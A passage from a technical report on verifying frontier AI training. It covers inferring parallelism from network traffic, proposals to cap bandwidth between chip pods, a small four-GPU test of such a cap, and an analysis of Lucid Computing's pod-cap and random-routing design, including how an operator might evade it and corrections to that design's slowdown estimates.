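1. It rules out most pairs before the job starts. Each server usually has eight network cards, and each card connects to a different switch, along with the same-numbered cards of other servers. Engineers call each such set of cards a rail. Communication software keeps network traffic within a rail by first passing data over NVLink to the right GPU, so seven eighths of the pairs never communicate over the network.
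2. Once the job is running, the system measures the throughput of every card once a second. It uses a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into frequencies, to describe each card's rhythm.
3. It groups cards with similar rhythms. Cards in the same position in different copies of the model have nearly the same rhythm, because the copies run the same program on different data. The groups should be about equal in size, the size must divide the number of cards evenly, and no group may contain two cards from one server. The group size gives the number of copies.
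4. It divides the number of cards by the number of copies, which gives the number of GPUs per copy. Traffic bursts reach the pipeline stages one after another, so the delays between them show which stage each card belongs to.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a 512-GPU job split like the example above. A card has 64 possible destinations in its rail but uses only nine, which fits its having seven counterparts in the other copies and two neighbouring pipeline stages. With the inferred layout, a round of pings among 2,048 cards takes 25 seconds.

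The last step also reveals the tensor split, although tensor traffic never reaches the network. If 512 GPUs hold eight copies of the model with eight stages each, then eight GPUs must share each stage of each copy. This calculation is reliable only if the developer used no other kind of parallelism. Context parallelism, which Meta used for the last stretch of Llama 3, would add another factor for the verifier to separate out. Liu and colleagues write that the same method can also classify newer strategies such as expert parallelism.

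Between March and August 2024, SkeletonHunter found 4,816 network failures. About 98% of its alarms were correct, and it caught over 99% of the failures, treating those that customers reported as the ones it missed. These figures measure fault detection, which is an easier test than getting every layout right. A misread layout may only cause SkeletonHunter to send more pings than necessary, but it could lead an inspector to wrongly accuse an operator of lying.

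### How detailed the records need to be

Coarse records are much less useful. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes an Ethernet cluster for developing language models, where the switches reported total traffic once a minute. The counters covered everything in a pod, so they couldn't show how much traffic came from any one job. Averaging over a minute also smoothed out the bursts. In the 70-billion-parameter example, one reading would cover about 28 training steps and hide their rhythm. Even SkeletonHunter's one-second readings would barely be fast enough, since detecting a cycle takes more than two readings per cycle.

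Logs from communication software contain much more information than flow records. Most training on NVIDIA hardware uses NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between GPUs. *MEGATRACE* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records every call a training program makes to this library. Pipeline stages use paired "send" and "receive" calls, while tensor groups use all-reduces and similar operations. Data-parallel groups use some of the same operations as tensor groups, but at the end of the step. A log of these calls therefore shows all three kinds of parallelism, including tensor traffic that doesn't pass through any switch outside the server. Recording the calls slowed training by only 0.16%.

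MEGATRACE is also closer to an inspector's task because it starts from a description of the job. It works out the expected sequence of operations from the model's architecture and layout, then compares the logs with that sequence to find slow or stuck GPUs. A verifier could compare a declared job with its traffic in a similar way. However, MEGATRACE's logs have the same weakness as on-chip counters, because the operator controls the servers that record them.

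### What does not carry over to inspections

Alibaba Cloud's control system lists the containers and network cards that belong to each job, so SkeletonHunter never has to tell jobs apart by traffic alone. An international inspector would have to treat that list as the operator's claim.

Optical taps could provide independent flow records, because they can log packet headers. However, SkeletonHunter compares many cards at once, while nacicankaya's cheapest design for links between pods records only one of 256 links at a time. A verifier might get around this by recording the links in turn and combining the results. If the recorder spent a minute on each link and counted bytes continuously, it would capture about ten of Llama 3's six-second steps per link and cover all 256 links in a little over four hours. That is too slow for small jobs, since over half of Alibaba's containers last less than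 an hour, but it should be fast enough for a training run that lasts months. This would need testing, especially on links that carry several jobs.

Traffic on scale-up networks remains hard to observe. These networks have no network cards, which removes important places to observe traffic, according to the developers of FabricPerf, a measurement tool listed in *Program Details*, the programme of the August 2026 SIGCOMM networking conference. FabricPerf instead measures from inside the GPUs' communication programs, and its developers tested it on a GB200 NVL72 rack. An inspector would again have to trust software on the operator's machines.

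The loss is only partial, though. If the developer in the example moved the job to seven NVL72 racks, each rack could hold at least one complete copy of the model, so the pipeline traffic would disappear from the records. Each rack would still have to send about 240 GB of gradient traffic per step, even if it held several copies and added up their gradients first. A verifier could therefore still estimate the model's size, but could no longer tell how the developer had split it.

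Ordinary engineering improvements can also make these estimates less accurate. The same conference programme includes ZipCCL, which compresses training traffic without losing information, and DynamiQ, which sends gradients at lower precision. Both make a model look smaller than it is. EPIC has Ethernet switches add up the GPUs' numbers, which would change which GPUs appear to exchange data. Theseus can change the communication schedule during a run. An honest operator might use any of these, so a declaration would have to include the communication software and its settings.

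The biggest difference is that fault-finding tools look for problems in known jobs, while an inspector may need to show that no undeclared training took place. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their inference can fail when customers debug or use unfamiliar kinds of parallelism. Low-communication training would also make the large bursts rare. The absence of a recognisable training pattern is therefore weak evidence that nobody is training.

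It seems better to have the operator declare every job, then predict the traffic each job should cause and investigate any traffic the predictions don't explain. Kimpson's power monitor similarly learns the declared work and flags everything else. Even a perfect match between predicted and recorded traffic doesn't confirm which data the operator used, because training the same model on different text produces almost the same flow records. Checking the data still requires replaying some of the computation.

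### What the records reveal about a developer

Encryption usually leaves the size, timing and destination of messages visible, so a developer can't protect the design of a model just by encrypting the traffic. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) showed that the amount of memory traffic can reveal a model's structure even when the memory addresses are encrypted. Another customer on the same hardware could observe that traffic by noticing when its own slowed down.

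In the 70-billion-parameter example, the verifier could estimate the model's size, width and batch size. The verifier could then roughly estimate the number of layers from the size and width, because an ordinary dense model has about 12 × layers × width² parameters. This gives 87 layers, while Llama 3 70B, which has the same width, has 80. The records would also show when the run started, how often it was interrupted and how efficiently it used the chips. They would not contain the model's weights, its training text or its answers.

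How much this matters depends on the developer. Meta and DeepSeek published most of these details, but several leading companies keep the size of their newest models secret. Flow records may reveal less about what a model is for. *Collective Communication Profiling of Modern-day Machine Learning Workloads* (2025) compared the training traffic of language models such as Llama and DeepSeek with that of image models. It found clear differences between the two types but similarities within each, so traffic might identify a language model without showing what the developer is training it to do.

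Software logs reveal far more than switch flow records do. The traces described in *A Distributed View from a Single GPU* (2026) include the parallelism strategy, the current training step and whether the GPU is in a forward or backward pass, and they can optionally include the transmitted data. A verifier who needs only transfer sizes and times should not collect logs like these.

The two sides could limit the exposure by comparing the records with the declaration on a computer that both have vetted. The computer would report only whether they match, so the inspectors would never see the records. Developers who rent their GPUs may also have less secrecy to lose than those who own them, since SkeletonHunter shows that a cloud company can already infer much of a customer's layout.

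## Capping traffic between groups of chips: the fixed-set proposal and its first test

An inspector who relies on taps and flow records has to interpret the traffic, and a dishonest operator has a strong incentive to make it misleading. An interconnect limit avoids much of that problem. The operator can run any program inside a group of chips, but the group can exchange data with anything outside it only at a low rate. That rate is enough for users' questions and the model's answers but too low for the gradients of a large model. The verifier has to confirm that the limit works and that no other connections exist, but doesn't have to read any of the data.

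### The fixed set

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed the idea in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute, and called it the "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how it would work. Each chip in a pod is allowed to connect at high speed only to the other chips in that pod. A root of trust, a secure component that the rest of the system relies on, verifies the connections. The chips also test for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an added chip, and stop working if they find any. The pod can still communicate with outside devices, but too slowly for several pods to train a large model together efficiently.

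A pod that can't accept new chips shrinks each time a chip fails, and O'Gara and colleagues list how to replace chips securely as an open question.

They also describe a more flexible, adjustable cap. Every chip would have a cryptographic identity, check the identity of any chip it exchanges data with, and refuse to connect to more than a set number of chips. A regulator could raise or lower that number later, but an attacker might also find a way to raise it.

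It is unclear which part of a cluster should enforce either version. Management software can monitor the whole cluster, but the operator may be able to tamper with it. A switch or network card can detect only the devices connected to it, so it can't determine how many chips are working together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chips could encrypt everything they send, and that an authority could limit the size of a cluster by controlling who gets the keys.

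When the fixed-set proposal was written, NVIDIA's H100 had dedicated hardware to encrypt its PCIe traffic, but a multi-GPU version would probably have needed the same for NVLink. NVIDIA's Rubin racks now encrypt NVLink too, so they already contain some of the necessary hardware. This encryption would make a copper tap's recordings unreadable, but it might help enforce a limit on traffic between groups of chips.

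### A limit for chips already in use

A fixed set has to be designed into new chips, so it would not cover the millions already installed. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) builds on a version by Scher and Thiergart that puts the limit in the network equipment instead. Each pod would have a physical switch with a fast setting, such as 400 gigabits per second, and a slow one, such as 1 megabit per second. Inspectors would check the setting through random visits and security cameras, without needing access to the operator's code, model weights or data.

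Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in less than two years. Its flexibility is also a weakness, because a government that left the agreement could switch the fast connections back on.

An example limit for the fixed-set proposal is based on Llama 3 405B. The pod in this example has 128 H100s, the number that held one copy of the model for most of its training. In ordinary data-parallel training, the pod would have to send about 810 GB of gradients per step and receive the same amount. At 6.2 seconds per step, that comes to 131 GB/s in each direction.

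They deliberately overestimated the bandwidth needed for inference by assuming that the pod only reads prompts, which is faster than writing answers. Scaling up Meta's published figures gives 40,000 tokens per second. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so each token can be identified with 17 bits, and the pod needs 85 KB/s. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

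Low-communication training narrows the safe gap. Scher and Thiergart assumed that such methods could cut traffic ten-thousandfold, to 13.1 MB/s. They proposed a limit of 1 megabit per second (125 KB/s) in each direction, which would make even this kind of training about 100 times slower.

| What crosses the pod's boundary | Bandwidth needed each way | Effect of a 125 KB/s limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the model | 17 KB/s | None |
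| Prompts to the model | 85 KB/s | None |
| Parameter changes in low-communication training | 13.1 MB/s | Training about 100 times slower |
| Gradients at every step | 131 GB/s | 75 days per step |

No limit could slow training in this example by much more than a hundredfold, because an operator who can't connect the pods can still train the model in one of them. The Llama 3 run used 128 copies of the model, so a single pod would take about 128 times as long, or about 24 years. That would still be a strong deterrent.

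Pipeline parallelism is a harder test for the limit, since it sends less data than a full gradient exchange. Even so, the 32 KB of activations that Llama 3 405B sends per token is about 15,000 times as large as the token. Scher and Thiergart considered a very deep, narrow model divided among 128 pods, which could train on only 12.5 tokens per second under their limit. Even if compression made training a hundred times faster, the run would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama 3's.

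### The gap for a newer model

Sarbakysh and Moskvin repeat the comparison for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up 1.34 TB as 16-bit numbers. If a group of chips sends and receives that amount every ten seconds, it moves about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second. DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same size, took 19.9 seconds per training step, which would halve the rate, so 10¹¹ bytes per second is a reasonable round estimate.

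The inference estimate assumes up to 10,000 tokens per second for each GPU and two bytes per token. A 72-GPU rack then needs about 1.4 MB/s, or roughly 10⁶ bytes per second. Training needs about 100,000 times as much.

The gap is still very large, but the limit would have to be higher than the 125 KB/s that Scher and Thiergart suggested, because a rack at the top of that range would need more than ten times as much. Text compresses well, which would help, but inference will probably keep getting faster, so an agreement would need a procedure for raising the limit without letting training through. There is currently room to raise it, since at 2 MB/s a pod would need nearly eight days to send one set of DeepSeek-R1's gradients.

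### How large a pod has to be

A pod must contain everything the model needs to answer a request. If Llama 3 405B were split between two pods, generating each token would require sending 32 KB of activations across the boundary. A limit of 1 MB/s would therefore allow only about 30 tokens per second across all users. Splitting the model by tensor or expert parallelism would be even slower.

The same goes for the key-value caches that DeepSeek's prompt servers pass to its answer servers. The groups of 4 and 18 servers would have to be in the same pod. Together they have 176 GPUs, too many for the 128-GPU pod in Scher and Thiergart's example.

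But serving a model takes far fewer chips than training it. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a handful of racks can run eight copies of a trillion-parameter model, and assumes that training one takes 8,000 racks.

The smallest practical pod grows with model size. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Llama 3 405B fit in the memory of six H100s. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* estimates that Fable, Anthropic's current flagship, has 6 trillion parameters, and the weights alone of a model that size would fill 75 H100s. Operators also have a commercial reason to want large pods. NVIDIA reports that each GPU serves more tokens as the NVLink domain grows from eight GPUs to 72.

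Larger and faster pods allow more training inside the boundary. At 40% of their eight-bit peak, 128 H100s would take about three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. One Vera Rubin rack, with only 72 GPUs, could do it in about four months using four-bit numbers. A limit on the number of chips would therefore weaken with each generation, so it would make more sense to define a pod's maximum size by its computing speed and memory.

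Faster pods also reduce the maximum slowdown that a limit can cause. Performing 10²⁷ operations in six months would take 63 Rubin racks. If each rack were a pod, cutting every connection between pods would make the run at most 63 times slower.

Limits on pod memory give the verifier some extra protection. Training takes 8 to 16 bytes per parameter, while serving a model can take one byte or less. A pod with just enough memory for the weights of a 6-trillion-parameter model could hold the training state of a model with at most 750 billion parameters. Real pods would need spare memory for key-value caches, so the protection would be weaker in practice.

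Some hardware already has a boundary. The short copper cables that make an NVL72 rack hard to tap also make it hard to extend the rack's fast network to other racks. A limit would apply only to the connections that leave the rack. A Google TPU pod, however, is far too powerful to serve as one unit, so an inspector would have to require Google to divide it, perhaps into its 64-chip cubes. An Ironwood cube has about 12 TB of memory, nearly as much as a GB200 rack.

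### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the idea on two cloud servers connected by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Each server had two A100 GPUs and no NVLink, so its GPUs exchanged data over PCIe at about 32 GB/s. A small program on each server reported that server's network counters every 15 seconds, and the graphs show five-minute averages.

For the forbidden workloads, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a 3.7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model across all four GPUs. The permitted workloads were generating text with Llama 2 70B, images with Stable Diffusion XL and five-second videos with Wan2.2. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, a low-communication training method, to see whether it would escape detection.

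| Workload | Traffic between the servers | Compared with 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation | About 10 KB/s | One hundredth |
| Image generation | Peaks near 700 KB/s | 70% |
| Video generation | Short bursts with long gaps | Below |
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s | 2,000 to 3,000 times |
| DiLoCo | Occasional spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s | 150 to 200 times |

The figures exclude the initial loading of the model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose 1 MB/s (8 megabits per second) as an alarm threshold or a hard limit. This is eight times Scher and Thiergart's figure, but within the range of 1 to 10 megabits per second that they suggest as a starting point for negotiations. A second alarm would go off whenever the servers exchanged more than 2 GB in an hour.

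Scher and Thiergart had worried that a limit might rule out services that generate images or video. Video was no problem in the test, because each clip takes so long to compute. The image results are less reassuring. That test ran at only one request every two seconds, so a peak of 700 KB/s works out at about 1.4 MB per image. A pod that produced one such image every second would exceed the limit, and a production pod with dozens of GPUs could produce many more. The operator could compress the images or negotiate a higher limit, but a higher limit would leave more room for training.

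Steady traffic could set off the hourly alarm without ever reaching 1 MB/s, because two gigabytes an hour averages only about 0.56 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider total volume more reliable than momentary speed, because readings taken every 15 seconds can miss short bursts. A hard limit restricts every burst, whether or not it is recorded.

DiLoCo reduced the total traffic from over 10 TB to around 100 GB, but the remaining spikes were still far above the threshold, and the monitor flagged them. A hard limit would have been less effective against DiLoCo than the monitor was. At 1 MB/s, DiLoCo's 100 GB would take only a little over a day to send, compared with almost four months for the ordinary run's 10 TB. The limit would be much more effective against a large model, because the amount of data in each exchange grows with the number of parameters. One exchange for Llama 3 405B would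 take more than nine days.

The experiment supports the basic claim that ordinary training and text generation produce very different amounts of traffic, but it is much weaker evidence about a real data centre. All the inference models were small enough to run without heavy traffic between servers, so the test did not include the large serving groups that make pod size a difficult question. It also left out scientific simulations and the small research experiments that take up much of AI companies' computing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested only a basic version of DiLoCo, and they regard later methods, which can reduce communication further, as the main threat to the approach.

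The most serious weakness, which on-chip counters share, is that the operator controls the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their monitor "trivially spoofable". It also covered only the main Ethernet connection and PCIe. A real system would need to include the storage and management networks, which would otherwise offer another route between pods.

Aaron Scher, who helped write the earlier proposal, supervised the project, so an independent test would be valuable. Sarbakysh and Moskvin have published their code, which should make such a test easier.

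### Loading a model through a narrow connection

Even honest operators will sometimes need to exceed the limit. Loading Llama 3 405B into a pod would take 75 days at 125 KB/s, and loading DeepSeek-R1 with one byte per parameter would take nearly eight days at 1 MB/s.

Scher and Thiergart suggest opening the fast connection occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest three other solutions. The verifier could set the limit on total traffic over a longer period, or make exceptions for rare bursts. The operator could also put the weights on a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them before sending them to the pod.

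The trusted server seems the safest of these, because an exception for large transfers could also let through parameter updates from a training run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading a model moves data in only one direction. This suggests raising the limit for data entering the pod but not for data leaving it. Pods that train together must both send and receive results, so they would gain little from a connection that is fast only for incoming data.

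An operator could also keep several approved models on disks inside the pod and switch between them without using the network. The verifier would then need to know what was on those disks.

### Reinforcement learning and small adapters

The case for interconnect limits is strongest for pretraining, in which a developer trains all of a model's parameters on a huge amount of text. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, because each pod can generate attempts at tasks by itself, and the finished attempts are mostly text, which takes little bandwidth to send.

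The pods still need updated parameters from time to time, and each full update of a large model transfers as much data as loading the model again. How much a limit would slow reinforcement learning therefore depends on how often the pods need updates and how often the rules allow large transfers. Rules that allow frequent model loading would make this kind of training easier. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning and say that limits may not be effective against it.

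Scher and Thiergart foresaw a related problem. If developers come to spend most of their computing on generating training data rather than updating the model, a limit on gradient traffic would not affect most of that computing.

Adapters are another difficult case. In a method called LoRA, the developer leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Only the additional parameters have gradients, so training an adapter with a thousandth as many parameters as the model takes roughly a thousandth of the traffic between copies that training the whole model would. Many such jobs would also fit inside one pod, where the limit has no effect.

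How much this matters depends on the agreement. A ban on new models larger than today's could allow adapters, because they only adjust an existing model. A ban on making existing models more capable would have to cover adapters, so enforcing it would require other evidence about what happens inside the pods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also want researchers to check whether adapter methods could replace ordinary pretraining, which would undermine even a ban on larger new models.

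### Moving the limiter into separate hardware

A limiter that the operator can't secretly reprogram would remove the prototype's worst weakness. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo built one in 2026 using DPUs, which are network cards with their own processors. It limits the bandwidth of each tray, a removable unit that holds chips in a rack. They consider its success evidence that limits are practical.

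A limiter on every tray would suit an NVL72 rack particularly well. The trays exchange most of their data over NVLink, which doesn't pass through the network cards, so the limiter could restrict everything else without interfering much with inference. In a pod of ordinary eight-GPU servers, the servers also use their network cards to work together, so the DPU would have to allow fast traffic within the pod and restrict the rest. To do that, it would need a trustworthy list of the pod's members.

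Even if the limit is enforced on a separate processor (the DPU), the verifier would need to confirm that the DPU is running the approved software and that no cable bypasses it.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a tougher test, which is in preparation. A programmable network card and a traffic shaper restrict what goes in and out of two servers with eight H100s each. The system has to detect traffic above the approved threshold while the servers do real work. A government-funded team will attack it without showing Lucid its plans in advance.

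Amodo's head, tomsmilton, estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that only about 15 engineers in the world work on AI verification full time.

Lucid Computing says that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 accelerators, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices and proving that each is correctly installed. With one limiter per eight-GPU server, 100,000 GPUs would need 12,500 limiters. Pods of 128 GPUs would need only about 780 if each pod had a single outside connection. A pod that only serves text needs just one slow cable to the outside, so an operator could remove the others, and inspectors could check visually for any that remain.

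## Capping pods and routing requests at random: the Lucid Computing design

A traffic cap gets weaker as developers find ways to train with less communication, so a verifier may want further obstacles. Lucid Computing's 2026 design brief, *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, adds two. Each pod has too little memory to train a model much larger than today's, and a router sends every incoming request to a random pod, which makes it hard for pods to pass a computation along a chain. The design aims only to make it uneconomic to pretrain a model larger than the current frontier, and its main example is a model ten times larger.

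Nobody has yet built the design or tried to attack it. An AI research tool, Claude's Deep Research, produced the appendix with all the calculations, but the formulas are simple enough to check by hand.

### What a pod contains

A pod has little more hardware than it needs to serve the largest permitted model. In the example, one GB200 NVL72 rack serves a mixture-of-experts model with 6 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 6 TB of the rack's 13.4 TB of GPU memory, leaving about 7 TB for key-value caches and activations.

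A traffic shaper limits the pod's uplink to 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. A router sends each request to a pod picked at random from at least 100. Pods have no direct links to one another, and users can't choose a pod. Answers go back to whoever sent the request.

The pod is allowed to run only inference. To search the web or run code, the model writes a request into its answer. Software outside the pod runs the tool and submits the result as a new request, which again goes to a random pod. Inspectors guard the network equipment with cameras, special enclosures and spot checks, and open the servers at least once to look for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones.

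### How much traffic a busy rack needs

The cap has to let through everything an honest rack could send or receive. Reading one token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses. Lucid Computing assumes that the 6-trillion-parameter model uses 400 billion parameters per token, so each token takes 8 × 10¹¹ operations. At half its listed eight-bit speed, the rack could read 450,000 tokens per second.

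Text averages about four bytes per token, so this comes to 1.8 MB/s, or 5 to 6 MB/s with a generous allowance for encryption and formatting. Images take 50 to 150 bytes per token, so a rack whose input is mostly images might receive 30 to 60 MB/s.

Outgoing traffic is lighter than incoming traffic. To generate one token for every conversation in progress, the rack must read all 6 TB of weights from memory, which it can do about 90 times per second. With a little over 1,000 conversations at once, it generates about 100,000 tokens per second, or 1 to 2 MB/s. A service that returns embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) could send about 10 MB/s. The cap of 125 MB/s is about twice the worst case, which is set by incoming traffic.

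This limit is loose, at 125 times the 1 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed for their small servers and 1,000 times the figure that Scher and Thiergart suggested for 128 H100s. It leaves enough bandwidth for image services, and an operator could load a 6 TB model in about 13 hours. But a looser cap does less on its own to prevent training, so the design has to rely more on the memory limit and the router.

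### Deriving the slowdown

Suppose an operator secretly tries to train a model with 60 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter, or 2.4 × 10¹³ per token. A rack running at 40% of its listed eight-bit speed performs 2.88 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Without any limits, each rack would therefore process tokens at a rate of *τ* = 12,000 per second.

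The training state takes 480 TB at eight bytes per parameter, so the operator has to spread the model over many racks. Using GPU memory alone (13.5 TB per rack in the appendix), the operator needs 36 racks. If the operator also uses the CPUs' memory, each rack holds about 30.5 TB and 16 racks are enough. Pipeline parallelism needs the least traffic between racks, so each rack holds one stage.

A pipeline with *S* stages has *S* − 1 boundaries. Each token causes two transfers at every boundary, activations forward and gradients back, for a total of 2(*S* − 1) transfers of *b* bytes each. Lucid Computing assumes the same model width as Llama 3 405B, so *b* is again 32 KB.

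With 36 stages, there are 70 crossings, and each token causes about 2.3 MB of traffic. Dividing the cap, *β*, by 2.3 MB gives about 54 tokens per second per rack. The normal rate is 12,000, so training is about 220 times slower, even before counting the router's effect.

The router adds a second penalty. A set of activations is useful only to a pod that holds the next stage. If a fraction *f* of the pods hold it, a message needs 1/*f* attempts on average to reach one of them, and every miss uses up part of another pod's allowance. When each pod has room for one stage out of 16, about one pod in 16 can use any given message. More generally, *f* is the memory of one pod divided by the size of the training state. The full formula is

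slowdown ≥ *τ* × 2(*S* − 1) × *b* / (*f* × *β*).

For 16 stages, the slowdown is 12,000 × 30 × 32,768 × 16 / 125,000,000, or about 1,500. If the operator could also compress the activations to a quarter of their size, the slowdown would fall to about 370. Lucid Computing's headline floor of roughly 350 comes from this second figure.

The table below applies the formula to racks with different amounts of memory. The 37 TB rack is NVIDIA's newer GB300 NVL72, and the 61 TB rack is hypothetical. All rows use the same training speed.

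| Memory per rack | Stages | Cap alone | Cap and random routing | Both, with activations compressed fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 TB (GB200, GPU memory only) | 36 | 220 | 7,800 | 1,960 |
| 30.5 TB (GB200, GPU and CPU memory) | 16 | 94 | 1,500 | 370 |
| 37 TB (GB300, GPU and CPU memory) | 13 | 75 | 980 | 245 |
| 61 TB | 8 | 44 | 350 | 87 |

Other ways to organise the training are no faster. In ordinary data-parallel training, the gradient exchange alone would make each step about 2,900 times longer. DiLoCo makes that exchange rare, but it requires each group of chips to hold a whole copy of the model. Here a copy fills at least 16 racks, so each group would have to run a pipeline over the capped uplinks, which is subject to the same bound.

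Without limits, 440 racks could finish a training run on 40 trillion tokens, or about 10²⁷ operations, in three months. With the design's 370-fold slowdown, the same run would take about 41,000 rack-years, so even 10,000 racks (720,000 GPUs) would need four years. The appendix puts the cost at $50 billion to $100 billion, based on $2 to $4 per GPU-hour.

### Checking the numbers

Most of the arithmetic is right, but it overstates the rack's speed by a factor of two. NVIDIA's figure of 720,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second assumes that half the numbers in a matrix are zeros that the chip can skip. Ordinary training uses full matrices, for which each GPU peaks at 5,000 trillion operations per second, or 360,000 trillion for all 72. The normal training rate is then 6,000 tokens per second, and every slowdown in the table halves, which lowers the floor from 370 to 185.

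The appendix used the same inflated speed to set the cap, so an honest rack would need only half as much bandwidth. Halving the cap to 0.5 gigabits per second would keep the same safety margin and bring the slowdowns back to their original values. The figure of 41,000 rack-years is unaffected, because chip speed hardly matters when the network is the bottleneck. For an operator who trains with four-bit numbers, 720,000 trillion is the correct peak.

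A second error makes the design look weaker than it is. For DiLoCo, the appendix leaves out the occasional exchange between copies of the model as negligible, at about 2 MB per token. But with 16 stages, the activations come to only about 1 MB per token, or a quarter of that when compressed. Counting the exchange would increase the slowdown, so the minimum slowdown given in the appendix still holds.

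The stated guarantee also varies, from at least 350 in the main text to only 100 in the appendix's summary. As long as the random routing works as intended, the lowest figure in the appendix is about 140, for an unusually narrow model with activations compressed eightfold.

### What changes the result most

The slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap. At 10 gigabits per second, the 1,500-fold slowdown in the table would drop to 150-fold, and the slowdown with compression would drop to 37-fold. An operator who negotiates a higher cap for a new video service would therefore weaken the protection against training by the same factor.

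Memory has a larger effect because it enters the formula twice. More memory per pod reduces the number of stages and increases the share of pods that can use each message. Doubling the memory from 30.5 to 61 TB cuts the slowdown more than fourfold. Lucid Computing's sensitivity discussion covers only the second effect. The slowdown for a GB300 rack is already below the promised 350 if the activations are compressed, so the cap would have to fall as racks gain memory.

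The slowdown also depends on the size of the forbidden model. A model with 12 trillion parameters, twice today's frontier, would train about 300 times slower, or 75 times slower with compression, assuming the same width and share of active parameters as in the larger example. An agreement that bans any model above the current frontier would therefore get much less protection against models just over the limit than the headline number suggests.

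### Where the bound fails

The design does not cover models that can train inside a single pod. At eight bytes per parameter, a GB200 rack with its CPU memory can hold the training state of a model with about 3.8 trillion parameters, though one rack would need over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, even with four-bit numbers. Lucid Computing argues that the cap and the router would still stop several pods from sharing such a job efficiently. This seems doubtful for the router, because an update to a model that every pod holds is useful to whichever pod receives it. Only the cap would then slow the exchange of updates. The design also does not cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning within one pod.

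Lucid Computing considers control over the routers the most important remaining risk. If the operator decides which pods share a router, the routing penalty can disappear. The slowdown then falls to between 90 and 220, or about 25 with compression. An auditor would therefore have to assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. Honest operators would lose little if the pods all serve the same model. After each reshuffle, a cheating operator would have to move 14 to 30 TB of training state into each pod again, which takes 30 to 70 hours at the capped rate.

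Even a 25-fold slowdown is a serious obstacle, because a training run that otherwise takes three months would take about six years on the same 440 racks. But it is much smaller than a 350-fold slowdown, and it would be risky to base an agreement on the higher number before anyone has tested the router. The routing argument, which the appendix calls a heuristic, assumes that a message sent to the wrong pod uses as much of the allowance as one sent to the right pod.

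Undeclared storage would weaken the bound just as extra memory would, although moving training data to and from disks is slow. Inspectors would have to limit each pod's storage and check it in person.

Better compression may be a bigger problem. Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026) report in *ResBM* that they cut pipeline traffic more than a hundredfold while pretraining a 2-billion-parameter model, with no significant loss of quality. Nobody has shown this at frontier scale, but the appendix allows for compression by a factor of eight at most. The floor of 350 is probably an estimate for the methods of a few years ago.

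Lucid Computing will include the random router in its planned 18-month test on two H100 servers. With two servers, a message reaches the right one half the time, so the test can show whether the equipment works but not whether the penalty grows as predicted with 100 pods. The company describes the setup as "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

### What random routing costs an honest operator

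When a user continues a conversation, the pod that generated the last answer often still has the key-value cache and only needs to process the new text. With 100 pods, a random router sends the user back to that pod one time in a hundred, so a different pod has to process the whole conversation for almost every message. Lucid Computing allowed for the resent text when it set the cap, but doesn't estimate the extra GPU time.

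This could greatly reduce throughput for coding agents. In *Routing and Cache Retention for Multi-Turn LLM Inference*, Miao, Nie and colleagues (2026) ran such agents on two copies of a model with eight H200 GPUs each. Alternating between the copies produced 1,505 tokens per second. Choosing the copy with the best matching cache produced 5,296, and their own system, which also chooses more carefully which caches to keep, reached 6,575. The agents averaged 72 turns per session, with about 43,000 tokens of input and 430 of output per turn.

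Requests like these would sharply reduce a capped rack's output. If the rack can read 450,000 tokens per second and has to read each request from scratch, it can handle only about ten such requests per second. It would then generate around 4,500 tokens per second, compared with the 100,000 that the appendix expects when the rack only has to generate output.

Other workloads would suffer less from random routing. In a second set of tasks with fewer turns and longer answers, Miao and colleagues found that choosing the copy with the best matching cache gained only 5% over alternating between copies. Cheng's *CacheRoute* (2026) reports that servers at Meta running a 70-billion-parameter model had 64% of the text in their caches when the router ignored the caches, and 93% when it planned for them. On two other workloads, planning helped little or not at all. In an experiment described in *Compositional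 Performance Modeling of LLM Inference Clusters with Hierarchical KV Caching* (2026), keeping each session on the same server nearly halved the text that had to be processed again. The average response time changed by only about 1%, because the same machine had to write all the answers either way.

The design can reduce a cluster's output by anywhere from almost nothing to more than two thirds. The loss is greatest for agents, because each tool result comes back as a new request. Random routing can also overload individual pods. Lucid Computing suggests letting a busy pod pause new requests for about ten seconds. It would limit how many pods may pause at once, because an operator could misuse the pauses to steer traffic.

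The design has a further drawback for operators with many models. A router may send any request to any pod behind it, so all of those pods need the same models. A model too large to share a pod with other models would need at least 100 racks, or 7,200 GPUs, no matter how few people use it.

Lucid Computing regards the inference-only rule as the heaviest burden on developers. Services that generate or classify text would need few changes. Researchers could not debug interactively, install their own software or write custom GPU code inside a pod, and fine-tuning would have to move elsewhere. An agreement would need another way to monitor the machines used for that work.

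### What the verifier no longer needs

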